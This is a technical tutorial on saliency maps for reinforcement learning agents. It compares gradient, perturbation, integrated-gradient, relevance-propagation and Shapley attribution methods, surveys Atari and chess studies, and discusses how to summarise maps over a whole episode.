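# Saliency maps for sequential decision-making agents: explaining single decisions and whole trajectories

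## Sequential decisions and saliency maps: the terms needed

A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each part of an input, such as a camera image, affects a machine learning model's output. (In the study of human vision, the term refers to the regions that draw people's eyes first.) Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. Many other systems make a sequence of decisions. For example, a program that flies an aircraft or moves a robot arm chooses an action, the world changes, and the program chooses again. Its saliency maps are harder to interpret than a classifier's because each output helps determine the next input.

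### One agent and one run

Suppose a small self-driving vehicle is on a straight road with a parked van ahead. The vehicle's controller is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including the vehicle's position, heading and speed, the van's position, and the road surface's grip. The agent rarely has access to the full state. It receives an *observation*, here a camera image and a speed reading, which may leave out things that matter. In this example, no sensor measures grip. The agent then takes an *action*, here a steering angle.

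The *policy*, written π, is the function that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Some policies return a single action, while others return a probability for each available action, such as 0.9 for "steer left" and 0.1 for "straight on".

Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by trial and error, using a numerical *reward* at each step. Suppose the vehicle earns 1 point for every second on the road and loses 10 for a collision. The sequence of states, observations, actions and rewards in one run is a *trajectory*, and a complete run is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

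$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a vehicle that survives two seconds and hits the van in the third has a return of 1 + 0.9 − 8.1 = −6.2.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected (average) return from that state if the agent keeps following its policy. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. If steering left has a Q-value of 20 and going straight has a Q-value of −8, a policy that chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 gives the state a value of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−8) = 17.2. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) define these terms in nearly the same way. Many agents also contain a network that estimates V or Q. This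 estimate can be wrong, so it needs to be distinguished from the return the vehicle actually collects.

### Gradients and the basic saliency map

An *attribution* assigns scores to inputs, or to steps of a run, for their part in an output. It needs an *attribution target*, the single number whose dependence on the input we want to explain. For the vehicle this could be the steering angle, the probability of steering left, or the estimated value of the state.

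The simplest scores come from derivatives, which measure how much the output changes relative to a small change in one input. If brightening one pixel by one unit, with everything else held fixed, turns the wheel by 0.2 degrees, then the derivative of the steering angle with respect to that pixel is about 0.2 degrees per unit. The *gradient* is the list of these derivatives, one for each input, and neural network software can compute all of them in a single backward pass.

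Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a saliency map for image classifiers. Their reasoning starts from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear. Close to any one image, though, a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the derivatives. So the map, for a target f and an input x, is

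$$M_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

For colour images, they took the largest of these magnitudes across the colour channels. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a pixel that would turn the wheel left can score the same as one that would turn it right. Some later users therefore keep the sign.

Simonyan and colleagues also checked whether high scores fall on the right object. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest and got 46.4% error, with five guesses allowed per image. The winner, which had trained on object locations, got 29.9%. The result is decent for a network trained on image labels alone, but it supports only the loose claim that high scores tend to fall on the object.

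A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input, not how much of the output that input accounts for. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output. Steering can behave in the same way. Once the wheel is at full lock, bringing the van slightly nearer doesn't turn the wheel any further, so the gradient map can be blank over the van even though the vehicle is steering to avoid it.

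### Other ways to score an input

*Perturbation* replaces the derivative with an actual change. One blurs, masks or replaces a part p of the input, runs the network again, and records the difference:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced}).$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and recorded the change in a classifier's output. The method requires running the network once for every part tested, but it doesn't require access to the network's internals. An image with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the covered object mattered.

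*Integrated gradients*, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat-function problem by collecting gradients along a route. Choose a *baseline* x′, an input that stands for the absence of whatever one wants to explain. Move in a straight line from x′ to the real input x, average the gradient along the way, and multiply by how far each input moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

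For the flat function with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the function's full rise. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, a property called *completeness*. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the line are enough.

The method's drawback is that it needs a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, and advise checking that the network's output for that image is close to zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, point out that black pixels are also features of images. An all-zero baseline could be even worse for the vehicle, because a distance sensor reading of zero means that the van is touching the bumper.

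*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts at the output and works backwards. The output f(x) counts as the total relevance. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of neuron i and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer. If a neuron with relevance 3 received contributions of 4 and 2, it passes back 2 and 1. Each layer hands on exactly the amount it received, so the scores on the input again have a fixed total, f(x). The rule misbehaves when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, a relevance of 1 splits into 50 and −49, and a common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. Sundararajan and colleagues have a deeper objection: two networks that compute exactly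 the same function can receive different scores because their internal wiring differs. Sarpong and Commey are milder, and hold that the standard rules avoid the problem on some architectures.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the d players are the inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The share of input i is

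$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where N is the set of all inputs. In words: let the inputs join one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that input i makes when it joins. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a 100-seat parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets a share of one third, the party of two included. The *efficiency* property states that the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the output with everything known minus the output with nothing known. Together with three other conditions (linearity, equal shares for players who contribute equally, nothing for a player who never changes the result) it singles out this formula and no other.

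Exact calculation needs v for all $2^d$ subsets, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so practitioners sample. They must also decide how to fill in the unknown inputs. Suppose a function returns its first input and ignores its second, and the two are correlated. The second input gets a share of the credit if practitioners infer unknown values from the known ones, because it carries information about the first, but it gets none if they fill in unknown values independently of the known ones.

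The methods give different results even on a very small example. Let $x_1$ be how near the van is and $x_2$ be how far it blocks the lane, each from 0 to 1. Let the steering output be their product, so that the vehicle turns only if the van is both near and in the way. At $x_1$ = 0.8 and $x_2$ = 0.5, the output is 0.4.

| Method | Nearness | Blocking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
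| Perturbation (set one input to 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values, unknown inputs set to 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

All of these rows are correct. Perturbation counts the product twice because removing either input reduces it to zero. The two rows for integrated gradients differ because they compare the scene with different alternatives. The van is clear of the lane in both alternatives, but it is distant in one and just as near as in the original scene in the other. Relevance propagation has no row because its rule applies to weighted sums, not to a bare product.

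Sarpong and Commey work through the same product function at the point (1, 1) and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also cite evidence that methods disagree at full scale. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its method, target and baseline.

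### Attribution to training data

All of these methods score the inputs of a trained network without changing it. Other work traces an agent's decisions to its training data, and is easy to confuse with these methods because it is also described as explaining decisions with trajectories. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) grouped an agent's training trajectories into clusters, removed one cluster at a time, and retrained the agent on the rest. They then found the retrained policies whose action in a given state differed most from the original action. From those, they picked the policy whose training data had changed least and attributed the decision to the cluster removed from that data. The trajectories here are past experience, and the method does not score any part of the run being explained.

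That field has its own problems. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the work. They found that three of its main claims partly hold, but could not support the one that rested on a study with human participants. Tracing behaviour to training data is harder when an agent gathers its own data as it learns, because the data change the policy that generates the next data. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, built a method for this setting and acknowledge that its scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a language model by rewarding known samples, then tested whether standard methods could trace the behaviour back to them. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no reference to the behaviour, scored 4.2 to 4.5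 times chance and matched or beat the best purpose-built method in two of three training runs.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) classifies explanations by whether they score features of the observation, steps of the trajectory, or items of training data. Saliency maps score features, and extending them to whole trajectories involves scoring steps as well.

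### Three questions about a run

The policy's output is the attribution target for explaining why an agent took an action at a particular moment. The estimated value or Q-value is the target for explaining why the agent expected to do well or badly, and the return is the target for explaining why the episode ended as it did.

Beechey and colleagues make the same division, calling the three targets behaviour, predictions and outcomes. They show that an input can matter a great deal to one target and not at all to another, using the example of a vehicle that follows road signs. Each sign shows the direction and distance to the destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and the vehicle turns right, so the direction on the sign explains the action. But turning left would have led to the destination by an equally long route, so the sign had no influence on the outcome, which is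 the distance travelled. The vehicle ignores the distance printed on the sign when steering, but anyone predicting the length of the trip would rely on it. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning often confused the three targets, and that none explained outcomes.

To explain the action or the expectation, we can keep the network frozen at one step. The target is an output of the network, the input is whatever the network received at that step, and every formula above applies as it does to a classifier. Explaining the ending also requires accounting for how a change at one step affects later observations. Suppose a patch of glare shifts the steering by half a degree two seconds into the run. By the fifth second the vehicle is slightly to the left of where it would have been, so the camera image is different and the policy responds to the new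 image. The policy may correct the drift completely, in which case the patch has no effect on the return despite its high score at second two. Or the drift may carry the vehicle too far to clear the van. The gradient of the steering angle at second two is the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires either a derivative that follows the change through the *closed loop*, the cycle of action, changed environment and new observation, or a second run with the glare removed.

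## The saliency map of a single decision

A frozen network has a separate saliency map for each of its outputs, and for any number computed from those outputs. So we have to choose which of these to explain (the attribution target) before choosing between gradients, blurring and other methods.

### How the target changes the map

Suppose the vehicle behind the van has two actions, steering left and going straight, and two inputs: its battery charge c and how far the van blocks the lane, b, each from 0 to 1. Let its network estimate the Q-values as

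$$Q(\text{left}) = 10 + 5c - b, \qquad Q(\text{straight}) = 10 + 5c - 9b.$$

Charge raises both equally, because a fuller battery means a longer drive whichever way the vehicle steers. At c = 0.8 and b = 0.5 the Q-values are 13.5 and 9.5, so the vehicle steers left. The derivatives depend heavily on the target:

| Attribution target | Charge | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of steering left | 5 | −1 |
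| State value, if the vehicle always takes the better action | 5 | −1 |
| Q-value of left minus Q-value of straight | 0 | 8 |
| Probability of left, if a softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities | 0 | 0.14 |

A map of the Q-value would be five times brighter over the battery gauge than over the van, even though the charge doesn't affect the steering. Subtracting one action's Q-value from the other's removes the battery's contribution, which both share, leaving only the van on the map.

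The difference between two Q-values fits how people usually ask for explanations. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining agents' behaviour, reports from philosophy and psychology that good explanations are contrastive, so "why left?" tends to mean "why left instead of straight?". With more than two actions, someone has to choose the alternative, and the map for "left instead of braking" can differ from the map for "left instead of straight".

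The last row of the table has the same pattern as the row above it but is more than 50 times fainter. This comes from the softmax, the function that most policies with a fixed list of actions use to turn action scores z (also called logits) into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_a}{\partial z_a} = p_a(1 - p_a).$$

When the two actions have scores of 6 and 0, the chosen action has probability 0.9975, and the derivative of that probability with respect to its own score is only about 0.0025. With scores of 1 and 0, the probability is 0.73 and the derivative is 0.197. An image patch that moves the scores by the same small amount in both cases will therefore look about 80 times less important when the policy is confident. Even a blur that halves the top score from 6 to 3 lowers the probability only from 0.9975 to 0.953.

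With two actions, the same factor p(1 − p) multiplies every pixel, so it dims the map of a frame without changing its pattern. Someone who compares frames, or plays them as a video with one brightness scale, may wrongly conclude that the confident policy is ignoring its input. Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't help, since its derivative is 1 − p, again 0.0025. Using the raw score does help, but it brings back the problem of the battery gauge. A pixel that adds 3 to every score changes the raw score but has no effect on the probabilities of the actions. The difference between two scores avoids both problems.

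A policy with continuous actions returns several numbers, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting, and the simplest approach is to make one map for each. Adding the numbers up first is risky because a patch's effects can cancel out if it increases one and decreases the other, and because the total depends on whether the angle is in degrees or radians. *STAR* (2026), a paper on robot control, instead projects the whole action onto its own current direction to get a single number.

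### Gradients of value and advantage

Some of the earliest saliency maps of deep reinforcement learning agents already separated the value of a state from the choice of an action. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that splits into two streams. One estimates the state value V, and the other estimates the *advantage* A of each action, meaning how much better that action is than the state's value. The network then recombines them:

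$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big),$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. Wang and colleagues took the absolute derivative of each stream with respect to the input frames, which gives two maps:

$$\big|\nabla_s V(s)\big| \quad \text{and} \quad \big|\nabla_s A(s, a^*)\big|, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a} A(s,a).$$

Later papers call this *Jacobian saliency*, after the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. In the racing game Enduro, the value map was bright at the horizon, where new cars appear, and over the score. The advantage map was nearly blank on an empty road and bright when a car was directly ahead, which is when the choice of action matters.

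The two published frames are only an illustration, but another measurement in the same paper shows why separating state value from action advantage matters. In the submarine game Seaquest, a network without the two streams had an average state value of about 15, while the average gap between its best and second-best actions was about 0.04. A pixel that changes the state value by 1% moves every Q-value by 0.15, nearly four times that gap, so a map of the chosen action's Q-value is almost entirely a map of the state value.

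Because the network subtracts the average advantage, the advantage stream can add any constant to all the advantages without changing the Q-values. A gradient of the stream's raw output may include the effect of this constant, so anyone repeating the method would be safer differentiating after the subtraction.

Plain gradient maps of game-playing agents tend to look like scattered dots. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared them with several alternatives on four agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. *Guided backpropagation* computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each rectifier (a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) on the way back. *Grad-CAM* works at a convolutional layer, whose feature maps $A^k$ record where in the image each learned pattern occurs.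 It averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight, then adds the maps up:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where y is the target and Z the number of positions in the map.

Rosynski and colleagues found plain gradients too noisy for debugging. Guided backpropagation gave the most stable maps, with highlights that stayed visible on most frames of a video. It also helped them find two programming errors in the value stream of a network that was scoring over 3,000 points in Seaquest, so they would not have noticed the errors from the score alone. Grad-CAM is supposed to be specific to an action, but they saw no relation between its maps and the action taken. For example, it didn't single out the fish that the submarine was fleeing or targeting.

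Rosynski and colleagues judged all of this by eye, which weakens their most ambitious conclusion, that an earlier criticism of guided backpropagation doesn't seem to apply to reinforcement learning. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that guided backpropagation produced much the same map after a network's weights were randomised, as an edge detector would. Rosynski and colleagues did not run this randomisation test. Atari games consist mostly of small objects on plain backgrounds, so an edge detector would also highlight the right things.

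### Blurring part of the frame

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blamed the poor look of gradient maps on the kind of change that a gradient describes. Moving every pixel slightly in the gradient's direction produces an image that the game would never show. They blurred one small region at a time instead, which makes an object's position uncertain without adding a new object. For the frame $I_t$ and a location (i, j), the blurred frame is

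$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j),$$

where A(I_t) is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M(i, j) is a soft spot centred on the location, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Only the current frame changes, and the earlier ones stay as they were. Their agents had one network with two kinds of output, the action scores $\pi_u$ and a value estimate V, and each got its own map:

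$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I')\big\|^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2.$$

They repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 locations per 80 × 80 frame. They used the scores before the softmax because those gave sharper maps. This would be expected when a policy is confident, since small changes in its scores then barely change the softmax probabilities.

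A weakness of the policy formula is that $S_\pi$ can be large even when the blur doesn't change the probabilities. If the blur changes two scores from (6, 0) to (3, 0), $S_\pi$ is 4.5. If it changes them from (6, 0) to (9, 3), $S_\pi$ is 9, although the probabilities stay the same.

The maps suggested strategies that were hard to see from play alone. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted a particular alien before the agent fired at it, and the value map highlighted it as the reward approached. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the value map suddenly lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for about 70 frames while the agent dug a tunnel there. These strategies were inferred by looking at the maps, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) later tested such claims experimentally.

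Greydanus and colleagues ran one experiment in which they knew what the saliency maps should show. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame and trained agents to imitate a strong expert. The hints encoded the expert's most likely action for some agents and were random for the control agents. Both kinds of agent reached human-level scores and looked alike in play, but their saliency maps clearly differed in all three games tested. The maps of the agents with useful hints were bright over the hint pixels.

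They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who correctly named the control agent as having the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1%, a net gain of seven students, while the share who named the agent that relied on hints fell from 48.4% to 25.8%. No group watched the videos twice without maps, so some of the gain may come from a second viewing.

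The experiment shows that blurring can detect a conspicuous cue that an agent relies on heavily, but not that subtler maps are accurate. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that Greydanus and colleagues could verify a map only for the hint pixels, because they had planted that feature themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program that matches the reference emulator exactly on 64 games, which lets researchers check attributions against a fully known mechanism. However, the program covers only the console and doesn't reveal the inner workings of a trained agent.

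### Scoring only the action taken

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses chess to illustrate a different problem with the blur maps, which is that they can highlight features irrelevant to the chosen action. In one position, the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every move, so the earlier formulas mark it as salient. They also mark a certain black pawn as salient because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive, even though the pawn has no bearing on the move played.

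Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), removes or blurs one feature at a time and computes two quantities from the Q-values before (s) and after (s′). The first, *specificity*, is the fall in the chosen action's share of a softmax over Q-values:

$$\Delta p = P(s, \hat{a}) - P(s', \hat{a}), \qquad P(s, \hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}.$$

The second, *relevance*, is meant to discount features that mainly reshuffle the other actions. It leaves out the chosen action, takes a softmax over the rest, and measures how far that distribution has moved using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is 0 if nothing has changed. SARFA then combines the two with a harmonic mean:

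$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

Suppose the vehicle can steer left, go straight or brake, with Q-values of 2, 0 and 0. The table compares three changes that removing part of the image might cause. Its third column applies the formula of Greydanus and colleagues to the Q-values.

| Effect of removing a part | New Q-values | Squared change, all actions | Δp | K | SARFA |
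|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action gets worse equally | −3, −5, −5 | 37.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only steering left gets worse | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Only braking gets better | 2, 0, 2 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

SARFA handles the first case, which corresponds to the white queen, as intended. In the last row, the discount for relevance lowers the score only slightly from 0.48. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so K has little effect unless it is about as small as Δp. The softmax also brings back the earlier problem, because multiplying every Q-value by ten would change the vehicle's map without changing its choices.

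Puri and colleagues tested the maps by giving 15 puzzles to 40 chess players of intermediate to strong club level. Players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map, 72.4% with a SARFA map, and 40.8% with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues. They solved 24.6% with the maps of Iyer and colleagues, whose method finds whole objects by template matching, as Saulières describes, and records the fall in the chosen action's Q-value. Puri and colleagues write that the Iyer maps were marginally better than none, but by their own figures players did worse with either the Iyer or the Greydanus maps than with no map.

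Three experts also marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices better than the other methods' maps did. On the same puzzles, the harmonic mean did better than a geometric mean, which ranks the pieces in a position the same way a plain product would. Both tests measure whether a map is useful or sensible to people. A program could pick the right move because of pieces that no expert would mark, and then a faithful map would score badly. SARFA also can't show the importance of an empty square, because there is no piece on it to remove.

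### A benchmark of perturbation methods

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) compares five methods by testing their maps against the networks of agents trained to estimate Q-values in Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, using 1,000 states from each game. The methods are SARFA; the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues; *occlusion*, which covers one patch at a time and records the chosen action's Q-value; *RISE*, which averages the output over many random masks; and *LIME*, which divides the image into regions of similar colour and fits a linear model to the effect of deleting them.

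Huber and colleagues first ran the randomisation test that Rosynski and colleagues had skipped. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and measured how much each map changed. A map that barely changes can't reflect what the network learned. Most of the methods passed, but the blur maps stayed fairly similar when the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into Q-values, was randomised. Replacing the blur with black spots made little difference, but using a formula that scored only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on that layer.

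The algebra makes this result plausible. Let Δh be the change that a blur causes in the features just before the output layer, and W the layer's weights. The original formula computes

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\|W \Delta h\|^2.$$

If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero, the average of this quantity is proportional to ‖Δh‖², the squared size of the disturbance in the features. So even a random output layer gives a map of where the blur disturbs the features most, and a trained layer may give a similar map when the sum covers many actions. Scoring one action uses only that action's row of W, and the result depends on whether the disturbance raises or lowers that action's output.

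Huber and colleagues then measured faithfulness by insertion. They started from a fully blacked-out frame, uncovered the pixels in order of saliency, 84 at a time, and tracked the network's output. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the output rises early and the area under its curve is large. They tracked two targets: the chosen action's Q-value, which mostly reflects the state value, and its advantage, calculated as its Q-value minus the average over all actions. The average areas for two of the games were:

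| Map | Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | Frostbite, Q-value | Frostbite, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 5.65 | 0.59 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.22 |
| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Occlusion was better at explaining the value estimate, while SARFA was better at explaining the choice of action. In the Ms. Pac-Man examples that Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA never highlighted the on-screen score, while every other method often did. The score reflects how well the game is going but doesn't help the agent decide where to turn. In Breakout, however, LIME did best on most measures.

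The ranking depends on what fills the covered pixels. Occlusion and SARFA both used black, as did the insertion test. When Huber and colleagues used random noise in the insertion test instead, a random map beat all the methods on advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Switching occlusion to grey and SARFA to blur restored their lead on the noise test but made them perform much worse on the black one. So these maps show how sensitive an agent is to one kind of change. Huber and colleagues expect the distinction between value and action to carry over to other kinds of input, but only for agents that choose from a list of actions. Continuous actions would need further adjustments.

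### Learned masks

All of these methods change one part of the image at a time or average over random changes, and they start from scratch on every frame. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a second network to produce the maps. Their system, VisionMask, takes a frame s and outputs one mask $m_i$ for each action i, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Each mask keeps some pixels and replaces the rest with a background r:

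$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i).$$

The agent, whose weights stay fixed, then scores every action on every masked frame. Let $z_{ij}$ be the score of action j on the frame masked for action i. If the agent really chose action a, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ai}}} - \log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

The first term is small when action a beats the other actions on its own masked frame. The second is small when action a scores higher on its own masked frame than on the frames masked for other actions. Earlier learned masks for image classifiers lacked this contrast. A third term pushes the agent towards equal action probabilities when it sees only the discarded pixels. A fourth keeps the masks small, since a mask that keeps the whole image would otherwise be an easy solution.

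Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. In Super Mario Bros, the agent took its original action on 95.9% of the frames masked by VisionMask, compared with 92.2% for Explainer, a learned mask designed for classifiers, and 16.9% for both SARFA and the blur method. The difference between VisionMask and SARFA was much smaller in a simulated motorway, where they reached 98.1% and 97.6%. VisionMask also had the best insertion scores in all six environments.

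The comparison favours VisionMask because its training rewards keeping the action the same under masking, which is close to what the test measures, while SARFA's scores were not designed to work as a mask. A mask trained to produce an action may also include pixels that are enough to trigger it, even if they were not what triggered it in the full frame. The choice of background also mattered. In Super Mario Bros, using black lowered the insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7. In a study of 63 participants who saw only VisionMask's maps, over 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent, but the study did not test their understanding.

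More recent work has had success measuring saliency by object instead of by pixel. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged over a fixed set of frames. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total for agents trained with two algorithms that learn Q-values, and about 20% for agents trained with two that learn a policy directly. When the bricks changed colour, the first group lost nearly all of its reward at some stages of training, while the second group's reward was almost unchanged. Changing the colour of the wall or the score display affected neither group. The first group's heavy reliance on bricks appeared whether Beylier and colleagues computed the maps with relevance propagation, plain gradients, gradients averaged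 over noisy copies of the frame, or perturbation, even though such methods often give different results for individual pixels.

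## Summing up saliency maps over an episode

The simplest way to extend saliency from one decision to an episode is to make a separate map at every step and then summarise the maps. An episode of T steps gives a table of scores

$$s_{t,i} = \frac{\partial f(o_t)}{\partial o_{t,i}}, \qquad t = 1, \dots, T,$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step t, i is one of its inputs, and f is the attribution target, such as the steering angle. Perturbation scores or Shapley values can take the place of the derivatives. A ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second produces 6,000 maps, so people play them as a video, plot them against time, average them, or look only at selected moments. Many studies do less than this. Beylier and colleagues note that researchers typically inspect a few isolated frames from a trained agent and interpret its strategy by eye.

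### Videos and plots against time

A video preserves the order of events. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long. The videos showed the Breakout agent switching into its tunnelling mode within a single frame, a change that an average over the episode would have hidden.

Their Pong agent often won with a shot that its opponent couldn't return. While the ball was approaching, the maps were bright over the agent's own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, even over the ball. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the game's predictability, since an agent that knows where the ball will go hardly needs to watch it. But the agent had a memory, and they blurred only the current frame. It may have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, so a dark region in one frame doesn't show that the agent is ignoring what is there.

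To plot saliency against time, one can add up the absolute scores over a region or object R at each step:

$$S_t(R) = \sum_{i \in R} |s_{t,i}|.$$

This gives one curve per object, which can be compared with events in the run. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) similarly analyzes saliency by phase of flight.

Both displays can mislead if each frame has its own scale. The common practice of dividing each map by its largest score gives every frame a bright spot, even when no input made much difference to the action, so the viewer can't tell at which steps the action was sensitive to the input. Using one scale for the whole episode fixes this, but a single extreme frame can make all the others look dark. A plot of the unscaled totals below the video avoids both problems.

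The meaning of a total depends on the method. With integrated gradients, Shapley values and relevance propagation, the signed scores at each step add up to the output, possibly shifted by the baseline, so plotting their total shows only that output.

### Averages

The three most obvious averages for input i are

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_{t,i}, \qquad \bar{m}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |s_{t,i}|, \qquad \bar{n}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{|s_{t,i}|}{\max_j |s_{t,j}|}.$$

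They can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose the vehicle makes three decisions while passing the van, using two inputs: how far the van blocks the lane, from 0 to 1, and the free space to the vehicle's left, in metres. The target is the steering angle in degrees, with left as positive. At step 1 the van is far away. At step 2 the vehicle pulls out, and would turn further left if the van blocked more of the lane. At step 3 it pulls back in, and would turn further right if the van blocked more of the lane, because it would have swung out further.

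| | Blocking | Free space |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, approaching | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Step 2, pulling out | 4 | 1 |
| Step 3, pulling back in | −4 | 1 |
| Signed average | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Average of absolute values | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| Average after scaling each step to a maximum of 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 |

The signed average makes free space look 22 times as important as the van, because the van's two large effects cancel. Scaling each step separately instead gives free space the full score of 1 at step 1, the same as the van gets at step 2, although the derivative for free space is 20 times smaller.

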